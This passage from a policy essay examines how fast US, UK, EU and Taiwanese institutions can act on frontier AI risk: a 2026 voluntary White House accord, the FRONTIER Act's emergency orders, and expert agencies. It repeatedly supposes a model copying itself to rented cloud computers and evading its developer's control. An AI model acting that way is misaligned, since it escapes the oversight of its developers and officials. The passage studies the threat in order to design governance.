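The president acted faster. On September 15 Johnson said he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, and two weeks later Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole system.

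The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it establishes no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). A company could therefore hire a lenient evaluator and ignore an unwelcome finding without breaking any law. The signatories did acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei called the accord only a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The accord took the White House two weeks, far less time than any legislature would ordinarily take, because it imposed no legal obligations.

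Voters then changed Congress, giving Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. It also lists more than a dozen AI bills and frameworks awaiting the new members. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on construction permits and the electricity costs of data centres, which senators had introduced only in September. The bill still needed a final vote, but its progress shows that Congress can move within weeks on an AI issue when members of both parties are worried about their voters' electricity bills.

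Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* ("Republicans in the US are trying to lock in weak AI regulation", 2026) reported that House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill before the new Congress sits on January 3, 2027. The bill's co-author Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has long wanted federal standards for AI. Lawmakers also disagreed over whether federal law should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. In November, Trahan was reworking it to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed. A strong override could stop the state legislatures that have so far been quickest to regulate frontier AI.

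Democrats also face obstacles of their own making. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues write that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats' 56 votes are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted to override. Nat Purser, who works on policy for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress. Without a deal that Trump will sign, a comprehensive statute may have to wait until his term ends in January 2029.

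### What an emergency power would change

If deliberation causes the delay, an official who can skip the hearings will act faster but miss what he would have learned from them. The argument from speed is strongest when veto points block a willing majority, because an emergency power lets one official bypass them. But in the United States the president holds most emergency powers, and in 2027 he will also be the hardest veto point to overcome.

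Emergency power helps least when leaders don't want to act. Trump said in September that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. If he is right, he did not hold back for lack of authority. The administration did use an older power against two models in June 2026, so it was not wholly unwilling to act. Trump would leave a new emergency power unused, or might use it for purposes lawmakers did not intend.

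Johnson, Paul and Barrasso had heard the warnings and did not want the proposed laws, at least not yet. A legislature that considers a bill and declines to pass it has made a decision rather than delayed, and people who want an emergency power because of that decision are trying to get around it. They can answer that the decision did not represent the public, since 64% of Americans in a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC thought AI was developing too fast. The usual remedy for that is an election, and voters used the one in November, though it did not change who was president.

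A better reply from defenders of emergency powers is that a crisis can change an official's mind faster than Congress can change a statute. On February 28, 2020, Trump told a rally that Democratic criticism of his response to Covid-19 was their "new hoax". Fourteen days later he declared a national emergency. If a president changed his mind about AI in the same way, he could use a power already in law that day, but without one he would have to wait for Congress.

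The 1933 banking crisis supports both sides. In his last days in office, Herbert Hoover considered using a 1917 wartime law to restrict bank withdrawals. His attorney general doubted that the law applied, and Hoover would not act without the public backing of Franklin Roosevelt, the president-elect, who refused. Roosevelt took office on March 4 and used the same law to close every bank in the country two days later. The power had existed under Hoover, but the country lacked a president willing to use it. The old law did, however, let Roosevelt act three days before Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which approved what he had done.

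The table suggests that a standing emergency power would save about a week in a crisis. Congress and the British Parliament took between zero and eight days to pass a law once their leaders wanted one and had a text. The interval is longer when counted from the first sign of trouble (45 days for the PATRIOT Act after the September 11 attacks), but much of that time went on deciding what to do, which an official with emergency powers would also have to do. A week could matter a great deal if a model were copying itself from one cloud provider to another, but much less if the first visible sign were a pandemic.

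This reply is also hard to reconcile with P3. All four of the fastest laws followed harm that everyone could see and that governments could still limit. If AI harm is irreversible from the start, leaders will change their minds too late, with or without an emergency power. If smaller disasters come first, leaders may change their minds in time, but legislatures may also have time to act. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was one such disaster. It helped bring AI safety before Congress within two months, and by the end of September the result was the voluntary accord.

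## What deliberation is for, and whether it can be quick

Congress and the British Parliament passed their fastest laws by leaving out most of the deliberation, the public reasoning by representatives that normally comes before a binding decision. An emergency power that skips deliberation loses little if deliberation is mostly ceremony, but if deliberation is useful, losing it adds to the right-hand side of the inequality for P5.

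### What skipping it costs

Deliberation makes people with power give their reasons in public. A senator who proposes a kill switch has to explain what it is for, and opponents, journalists and judges can hold him to the answer. Deliberation also lets those a rule will affect tell the people writing it what they have missed, as a pharmacist might have done over Senator Paul's question about prescription software.

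Deliberation also catches errors. After a series of bombings in 1919, which American officials blamed on foreign anarchists, Attorney General A. Mitchell Palmer's agents rounded up between 5,000 and 10,000 immigrants for deportation. The Labor Department had issued 5,000 blank warrants, so agents could arrest people first and fill in their names afterwards. *Three Models of Emergency Politics*, by the political theorist Bonnie Honig (2014), describes how Louis Post, the assistant secretary of labor, took over the cases and read them one by one. Agents had relied on Communist Party membership lists, which the party had padded with lapsed members and names from other organisations. Within three months Post and two assistants freed at least 2,000 people, and perhaps as many as 6,000. Post had friends on the radical left and looked for grounds to release people, so not every release shows a mistake.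 But three people reviewed thousands of cases within three months, which suggests that careful review need not be slow.

Deliberation also helps secure what political scientists call losers' consent. People who lose a vote usually obey the result, partly because they had their say and can try to reverse it at the next election. If a president shut down a popular AI model by decree, the developer would probably sue, and many users would see the order as one person's whim. But consent can come quickly when almost everyone already agrees, as when the Senate unanimously passed the CARES Act six days after its introduction.

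### Who gains from speed

William Scheuerman, in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), argues that faster social and economic life has unbalanced the separation of powers. Constitutional designers expected the executive to act quickly and built legislatures and courts to be slower and more thoughtful. As more problems seem to need an immediate answer, more decisions go to the executive, even if nobody has voted to move them there. Scheuerman described the older liberal democracy as "dependent on slow rather than fast passage of time", a phrase that IPS Journal's *Welcome to high-speed democracy* quotes with approval.

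Scheuerman's account helps to explain why people who accept P1 and P2 turn to the president, but there are reasons to doubt that presidents use speed well. A president can sign an order in a minute, but the knowledge he needs is spread across departments that take time to consult. If he acts before consulting them, he relies on the few people around him, who are the least likely to object. IPS Journal describes the result as government by fiat by a small group of ruling-party politicians. Scheuerman's account is also mainly theoretical, and the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen complains in *SLOMODEMO* that theories of social acceleration lack causal and empirical precision. It is best treated as a plausible explanation that nobody has measured well.

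### Thinking beforehand

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, called it "spurious" for governments to claim that urgent action leaves no time for deliberation, in a 2011 interview with The Rumpus titled *Emergency Thinking*. Her book *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) argues that people can deliberate in advance and practise what they decide until it becomes routine.

Her simplest example is cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). When someone's heart stops, brain damage begins within minutes, often before an ambulance can arrive. A trained passer-by does not have to work out what to do, because doctors argued for years over how hard and how fast to press on the chest and checked their answers against patient outcomes. The passer-by only has to notice that the person is unresponsive and not breathing normally. Guidelines tell people who are unsure to start pressing anyway, because compressions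 rarely do serious harm to someone who did not need them.

Scarry applies the same idea to whole communities. As Honig recounts, towns in Saskatchewan sign mutual aid contracts for floods, fires and droughts and rehearse them every year. The contracts specify who brings which tool, so that people don't all bring shovels and no rope. Switzerland supports bomb shelters for all its inhabitants, but the United States built elaborate shelters for its leaders and none for the public. American plans give key officials special passes to get through traffic in a nuclear emergency, but nobody has told the drivers who would have to make way. Scarry concludes that even secret emergency plans end up needing the public's consent.

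A government that ordered an AI shutdown would have the same problem. Suppose a model has copied itself to rented computers, and at 2 a.m. an official phones the cloud company and tells the engineer on duty to cut the power to 4,000 machines. The engineer has to know that such an order exists, that the caller is genuine and that her employer will back her. A yearly public exercise could settle all of that without revealing anything about a particular model.

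### A danger nobody foresaw

Scarry's examples are mostly familiar dangers, such as cardiac arrest, floods in prairie towns, and nuclear war, which governments had imagined in great detail. Honig contrasts them with AIDS, which was unexpected and had no precedent. When American doctors reported the first cases in 1981, there was no drill to follow, and the federal government responded with indifference. Six years later, activists formed ACT UP, whose members learned the science of drug development and won a voice in clinical trials. Some wanted less procedure and demanded that researchers and the Food and Drug Administration admit dying patients to trials without waiting for the normal process.

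People deliberated during the AIDS epidemic while the emergency was still new, and those most affected contributed knowledge that officials lacked. But this took years, and about 100,000 Americans had died of AIDS by the end of 1990. If P3 holds for AI, there would not be that much time.

Preparation can still help with a surprise if the response is familiar. Nobody had predicted the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, but ambulance crews had a plan for spreading large numbers of injured people among the city's hospitals. According to Honig, this was a large part of why everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. The plan worked because it dealt with casualties, whatever their cause. Similarly, many of the steps for responding to an AI-run cyberattack, such as disconnecting infected machines, are the same ones used against human hackers. Loss of control is closer to the AIDS case, since no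 one has rehearsed a response they know will work. This fits the pilot ratings by Mengesha and colleagues.

Officials sometimes have to improvise when their plans don't cover an emergency. One tradition, associated with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, treats such moments as exceptions in which ordinary norms no longer apply. Nomi Claire Lazar rejects this view in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009). She argues that the values behind emergency powers are the same ones that operate in normal times, so liberal-democratic values can stay in force when time is short. For example, an ambulance driver may go through a red light but must still watch for pedestrians. Similarly, an official who shuts down a model without a hearing still owes its developer an explanation and a hearing afterwards, and should warn any hospitals that use it. Lazar's view is less helpful in deciding whether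 to shut the model down. Her opening chapter, *The Problem of Emergency*, describes an everyday tension between order and justice that becomes spectacular in a crisis, and someone still has to choose between them.

Honig wants more than the survival of ordinary values. She sees emergencies as chances for citizens to claim power themselves, as ACT UP did, and not only to limit how the executive uses it. The idea is attractive for a crisis that lasts years, but it offers little for one that lasts a night. Frightened citizens may also want the wrong things. Post, an appointed official working through case files, was protecting immigrants at a time of widespread fear and xenophobia.

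### An afternoon in Taiwan

Some evidence suggests that ordinary citizens can deliberate about AI quickly. On March 23, 2024, 447 people in Taiwan spent an afternoon online discussing how large platforms should handle false and AI-generated content. Audrey Tang, then the digital affairs minister, has often presented the event as the source of Taiwan's law against scam advertisements, though the event's official topic, "information integrity", was broader.

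The organisers used deliberative polling, in which people answer a survey, discuss the issues using balanced information, and then answer the survey again. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that the government sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. The organisers chose a sample from these to match the population by age, gender and region, and added groups of digital industry workers. Software split participants into 44 groups of about ten and managed their speaking time. Each group watched two short videos, discussed policy options and sent questions to a panel of experts. 436 people completed both surveys.

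Less than 1% of the people who got a text replied, and the participants were unrepresentative. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that 88% had a college or graduate degree. About 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, though the target was about half.

The discussion changed some minds. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83% to 56%. Support for suspending AI systems that broke information standards until they had passed a review fell by only 7 points, to 83.5%, which suggests that a public can discuss the principle of a shutdown power in an afternoon. About 85% said platforms should bear the primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86% said the government should, but they cannot both have the primary responsibility. The survey let people support every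 option, so these answers are less useful to a legislature, which has to choose.

Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in April. On May 9 the cabinet approved an anti-fraud package under which platforms that failed to help remove fraudulent content risked heavy fines or suspension, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The legislature passed the fraud act on July 12, as Tseng and Yang record in *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*. That was 64 days after the cabinet's approval and 111 days after the assembly, where the public had deliberated for an afternoon. The EU's AI Act took much longer. The law professor Lo Cheng-chung (2024) wrote that legislators had passed the new laws without much debate, which he took as a sign of broad consensus,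 but he complained that the government did not expect to implement them until the following year.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the assembly. About two weeks beforehand, Tang had told a legislative committee that the government planned to regulate large advertising platforms, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. A year earlier, the legislature had raised the maximum sentence for deepfake fraud to seven years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan amends criminal law to curb fraud using deepfakes* (2023). The assembly probably strengthened the case for a law the government already wanted.

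The law's results are also disputed. Tang says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% and that the problem is "all but solved". In August 2025 Premier Cho Jung-tai conceded that the public was unlikely to be satisfied with progress against fraud so far, though he was talking about scams of all kinds (Taipei Times 2025).

Fraud was also an unusually easy subject because the parties agreed on it. Taiwan's National Immigration Agency reported that ruling and opposition lawmakers joined forces in committee to raise the penalties. International IDEA's *Taiwan* (2024) describes how, that same spring, opposition parties pushed through an expansion of the legislature's powers amid street protests. A citizens' assembly cannot produce cross-party agreement where the parties do not want it, and in Washington the president might veto the result. Fraud also required no secrecy, since fake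 advertisements are public, but a government could not show 447 random citizens the details of a test in which a model helped to design a pathogen.

### Deciding in advance and deciding in the moment

Even in Taiwan, it took months to turn an afternoon's discussion into a law, so no assembly could judge a model on the evening it misbehaved. But much of what goes into that judgement can be settled in advance, including how much risk is too much.

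Suppose officials think there is a chance *r* that a model is about to cause a catastrophe with a loss of *L*, and that a shutdown would prevent it. If the model is in fact harmless, shutting it down costs its users and developer *C*. The shutdown is worthwhile when *r* × *L* > (1 − *r*) × *C*, which means when

*r* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

With CPR, the harm from acting unnecessarily (*C*) is close to zero, so the guidelines tell people to start chest compressions if in doubt. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks rely on might cost $1 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion (*L*), a shutdown is justified once the probability of catastrophe (*r*) exceeds about 0.1%. Legislators can debate *C* and *L* for months beforehand and hear from the hospitals and banks, so only *r* has to be estimated during the emergency.

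A threshold as low as 0.1% is hard to use directly because nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance. An anxious official could therefore justify shutting down almost anything. It is safer for the law to name observable signs, such as a model copying its weights to computers outside its developer's control. These signs will go out of date as models change, but the public can revisit them. Tang told the companies in April 2024 that her ministry aimed to hold assemblies at least twice a year.

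A legislature can also decide in advance who gives the order, whom they must notify and how the order ends. Legislators can probably agree on these rules more easily before anyone knows which company the power will be used against or which party will hold it. The law professor Bruce Ackerman's well-known "emergency constitution", for example, requires a larger legislative majority each time an emergency is renewed.

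Nobody can decide in advance whether a particular model will be dangerous at a given moment. The evidence may be technical, secret and incomplete, and the developer, which knows the model best, has an interest in the answer. Judges or a panel could review an emergency order within days, much as Post reviewed his warrants. But the person who gives the order needs recent test results and staff who can interpret them, and a legislature would have to fund both long before an emergency.

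## Fast-acting expert agencies for AI

An expert agency can have test results and technical staff ready before a crisis because it deals with the same kind of product every day. Delegating to such an agency is also the most familiar way around P2, but it saves no time on the first case. If a statute takes nine months to pass, about as long as California's SB 53 took, and the agency needs one month to judge a model, the first model waits ten months for a decision and the next waits one month.

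### How long agencies take

An agency's speed depends heavily on what it is doing. Under a licensing system, nobody may sell a product until the agency approves it. In pre-deployment review, a company tells the agency its plans, waits for a fixed period, and may go ahead if the agency does not object. A recall takes a product off the market after it has been sold. A rule binds a whole industry, and American agencies must normally publish a draft and consider public comments before issuing one, though they can sometimes issue an interim rule at once and take comments afterwards.

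| Instrument | Usual time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 8 to 12 months | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) target for deciding on a new drug, after clinical trials |
| Licensing | 5 to 9 years | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification of a new type of aircraft |
| Pre-deployment review | 30 to 90 days | 30 days for large mergers, 90 for new industrial chemicals, often longer in hard cases |
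| Ordinary rule | About 4 years | Average of 16 rules that congressional auditors studied in 2009, with a range of 1 to nearly 14 years |
| Interim rule | Weeks or months | 57 days for a 2021 rule on vaccinating hospital staff |
| Recall or emergency order | Days, once the agency is convinced | FAA directive on the Boeing 737 MAX, 9 days after a crash in 2018 |

The FDA's target for reviewing a drug is short because the company has already spent years on trials. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei puts the whole process at seven to eight years and worries that a surge in AI-designed drugs will overload the system.

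An agency can therefore deal with a single product in days or weeks but may need years to write rules for an industry. The argument from speed depends mainly on the quick decisions, such as an order about one model. But the official who gives the order has to know what counts as unsafe, and the industry-wide rules usually define that.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, warned in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that commercial pressure could easily make reviews just before release rushed. Models can also leak or be misused inside the company before release. She would rather have regular checks, perhaps every quarter, on the most capable models within each company. An agency that did this would already know something about a model when it had to decide quickly.

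### Ten years of proposals

The proposals for an AI agency differ most in what happens to a product while the agency is still making up its mind.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), by the American lawyer Matthew Scherer, proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe without banning uncertified ones. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence, while companies behind an uncertified system would face strict liability, paying for the harm it caused however careful they had been. This would give companies a reason to seek approval without making them wait for it. Like other threats of a lawsuit, it works less well for catastrophes.

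Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed an agency with stronger powers over the most dangerous algorithms. It could set standards and require disclosure, and it could keep those algorithms off the market until their developers showed that they were safe and effective. The FDA gained the power to check the safety of drugs before sale only in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people. If P3 is true, an AI agency would have to be created before a comparable AI disaster.

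In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that the most capable general models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that these models can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were building. Regulators would also get enforcement powers, which might include requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. They recognised that licensing risks regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

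In June 2026 Amodei called for the government to have power to block or reverse the release of a model. He had previously favoured disclosure rules because, he said, the risks in 2023 and 2024 were too vague for lawmakers to target well. Under his plan, a qualified third party would test models trained with more than a set amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if one of these risks was unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism. He based the plan on the FAA, but would also accept private testers that the government authorises and inspects. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

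*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence. People who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and some people think existing models already do. The agency would probably have to settle that question, and in doing so would come close to deciding what the law bans.

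A slow agency leaves the public exposed if companies may release models until it acts, but it prolongs the pause under Sanders's bill. If the new agency took four years to write its rules, as in the auditors' study, the pause would last at least that long. People who think the risk is extreme may welcome a long pause, but Congress would have voted for it without knowing how long it would last.

### The FRONTIER Act

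The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would let developers sell most models without permission. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model by the time they released it, and report critical safety incidents, such as a theft of weights or a loss of control, within 72 hours. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license private assessors. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one. The assessor would report on the developer's safeguards, including its internal use of unreleased models, at least every six months, which would go some way towards the regular checks Toner wants.

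The under secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules. Once the first assessor with room for a client was licensed, the largest developers would have a year to hire one. Even if everyone met the deadlines, assessments might not become compulsory until at least 18 months after the bill passed. If the length of tasks that AI models can do kept doubling every four months, it would grow more than 20-fold in that time. Agencies also miss deadlines. A January 2011 law, for instance, set deadlines for new food safety rules. The FDA missed several, was sued by advocates, and finished most of the main rules in 2015 and 2016.

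The under secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation but could not lower it. Raising it would spare smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. But if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. As introduced, the bill would override state laws on developers' safety disclosures, audits and incident reports with no end date, whereas a June draft had a three-year limit. Lau and colleagues write that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte on a revised version, which would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that she had released a summary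 of her changes but not the full text.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission already has powers like these. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. It can demand documents and test a model itself, including through access to its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to dangerous models.

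The European Commission normally has to give a developer at least 10 working days to respond before ruling against it, though the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. The procedure is far quicker than passing the EU AI Act, which took 1,198 days, but it is slow if a model is copying itself between cloud providers.

Much of the Commission's work before August 2026 was preparation. In July 2025 it published guidelines and received a voluntary code of practice from independent experts, which developers could sign to show that they were complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not issue fines until August 2026. It has not held its full powers long enough to show how it would act in a crisis. But those powers show that legislators can give an agency the authority to recall a model without declaring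 an emergency.

### Whether agencies are fast and good enough

Slow rulemaking counts against agencies on P4's claim about speed. Companies can also sue, and a court may suspend a rule for months or strike it down. In 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, so an AI agency could not expect them to accept its reading of a vague phrase such as "unacceptable risk".

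Defenders of agencies can reply that most of this delay affects general rules, and that a statute can let the agency issue orders about individual models without waiting for those rules. Courts still tend to respect an agency's findings of fact and technical judgement, and Congress can still expressly give the agency discretion. *Loper Bright* therefore mostly means that Congress has to write statutes more carefully, which takes time before a law passes but could save years of litigation.

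Industry capture is a more serious objection, since it affects whether the agency acts well. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared Amodei's proposal to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that it keeps generic drugs off the market. The comparison fits the FRONTIER Act less well, because the Act's heaviest duties fall on companies about as large as Anthropic or larger. The Examiner's complaint about open models is stronger. Nobody can take back published weights, so a test of whether a release is reversible would favour companies, like Anthropic, that keep theirs private.

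An agency can also become dependent on the companies it regulates, because they know the product best. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. In October 2018 one of these planes crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA quickly issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to the fault, but it made the mistake of letting the planes keep flying. It estimated in its own analysis that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after China and the European Union had done so.

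This is a problem for Amodei, who wants to model AI regulation on the FAA. He could answer that commercial flying is extremely safe overall, and that Congress tightened the FAA's oversight of manufacturers in 2020. But the FAA has learned largely from crashes, and P3 rules out that approach.

The FRONTIER Act repeats part of the arrangement with Boeing, since the developer would choose its assessor and presumably pay it. The assessor would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct. However, it would have to prove its independence from the industry, and could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe. The government could assign the assessors or do the testing itself, which would be a simple improvement.

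The hardest objection in the United States is presidential control, because Congress could not safely rely on an "independent" AI commission to stand up to a president. In 1935 the Supreme Court held that Congress could stop a president from dismissing members of certain commissions without good cause. The Court has narrowed that protection since 2020, and in 2025 it let Trump keep several dismissed commissioners out of office while they sued. An executive order in February 2025 also made commissions submit their significant rules to the White House for review.

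The FRONTIER Act would not create a fast-acting expert agency. It would give the power to stop a model to the secretary of commerce, whom the president can dismiss at any time. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could overrule her. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, had influenced his decisions on a chip customer suspected of smuggling. A department spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. A secretary with such ties might act more slowly against one developer than against its rival.

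The best reply is that written findings and courts can restrain a partisan agency even when its members have no job protection. A president who wanted to punish a company would need evidence that its model was dangerous, and the company could challenge that evidence. These checks protect against wrongful shutdowns much better than against inaction. If an agency declines to look at a favoured company's model, there may be no order to challenge. For people who fear a catastrophe, inaction is probably the greater danger. In the United States, P4 therefore depends a good deal on who is president.

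### Where agency power becomes emergency power

An agency can use its ordinary powers without waiting for an emergency, but it must follow set procedures. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an American agency normally has to consult the public before it makes a rule and explain its reasons, and a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A company that loses its licence can find out why and appeal, and its competitors have the same protections in later cases. An official using emergency powers may have to follow far fewer of these procedures.

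In practice the difference is one of degree, because agencies have their own shortcuts. The 1946 Act lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", when they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". According to congressional auditors, agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal, most often citing good cause. Many of these rules were routine, but agencies use the exception too often for it to be reserved for emergencies.

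Courts do police agencies' claims of good cause for acting without notice. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down an interim rule that let the engine maker Navistar pay penalties and keep selling engines that broke pollution limits. The Environmental Protection Agency had issued the rule without notice because Navistar was about to run out of the credits that allowed the sales. The judges held that rescuing one manufacturer from the results of its own choices was not good cause.

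In January 2022, the Supreme Court allowed a rule requiring Covid-19 vaccination for staff at hospitals and other facilities that received certain federal health funds. Opponents had argued that the agency could not claim it had no time for public comment after spending two months writing the rule, but the Court disagreed, pointing to the approaching winter flu season. On the same day, the Court blocked a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested, because Congress had probably not given the workplace safety agency such broad power. An AI agency that relied on an old statute would face the same question about its power, however urgent the danger.

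The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a true emergency power in its section on emergency orders, which would let the secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as the model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

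Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on March 1. She could issue it before making a full finding, and without warning the developer if she judged the risk too imminent. The developer would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show adequate evidence, and she would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The order would lapse by April 15 unless she replaced it with a final order based on written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and she could renew it only by making new findings. She would have to send each order to Congress within three days.

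The bill would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one was issued, except for claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. A secretary could therefore stop a model for up to 45 days, let the order lapse and apparently never have to defend it in court. She could not issue another order on the same facts, but losing six weeks to rivals might badly hurt a developer, and merely threatening an order could help an official who wanted a favour.

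The section would also be the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still try to cite another reason, such as foreign policy. But in a dispute over whether a model was about to cause a catastrophe, he would have to follow a procedure with deadlines and written findings, even if the secretary running it was his own appointee.

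## What counts as an emergency, and declaring one before any harm

A developer that received an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would probably argue first that no catastrophe was "imminent". Other emergency laws depend on similar words. If P3 is right and an AI catastrophe would be irreversible, officials would have to declare the emergency before any harm occurred, and sometimes they would declare one over a harm that was never going to occur.

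### Four marks of an emergency

An emergency in the ordinary sense is a danger that is grave, sudden, temporary, and beyond what ordinary means can deal with, such as a flood that cuts off a town. Elizabeth Goitein, who directs work on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, defines emergencies similarly in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025), as "sudden, unexpected crises that require immediate action". She describes emergency powers as a stopgap until the crisis passes or Congress has time to act.

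Few people doubt that an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI would be grave, but people disagree about how likely AI makes either one.

Suddenness is harder to judge, because a particular AI disaster might be sudden even though the general risk is not. Computer scientists have worried about machines escaping human control since at least the 1950s, and a legislature can prepare for a danger it has known about for years. But a town on a river also knows that floods happen, and a flood can still arrive overnight.

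Ordinary means can fail because the law does not provide for the situation or because the legislature has refused to act, and only the first makes a good case for emergency powers. In 2019 Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had repeatedly refused him the money. Goitein quotes him as saying, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." He was arguing from speed without P1 or P3, since he did not claim that building the wall more slowly would be a disaster. Anyone who wants an emergency declared over AI because Congress will not pass a bill has to show how their case differs from Trump's.

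AI risk fits worst with the last mark of an emergency, that it is temporary. Flood water recedes, but people who know how to build a dangerous model will still know next year, and will probably have cheaper computers. An emergency declared over AI in general would either end while the danger continued or go on indefinitely. The dangerous period may be short, however, if defences catch up. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since the same models that find flaws in software can help to fix them, but it is harder to see what would end the danger from superintelligence.

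A single incident fits the definition of an emergency much better. If a model copied itself to rented computers, the danger would be grave and sudden, ordinary procedures might all be too slow, and the emergency would end when engineers had found and deleted the copies. Emergency law therefore suits AI incidents better than AI risk in general, which looks more like a job for ordinary regulation.

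### What the law requires

The laws below differ a good deal in whether a government can use them before any harm.

| Law | Key words | Before any harm? | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (US, 1976) | None | Yes | Up to 137 powers in other laws |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US, 1977) | "unusual and extraordinary threat" | Yes, if the threat is largely foreign | Freezing foreign-linked property, blocking transactions |
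| Civil Contingencies Act (UK, 2004) | "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur" | Only just before | Temporary regulations on almost any subject |
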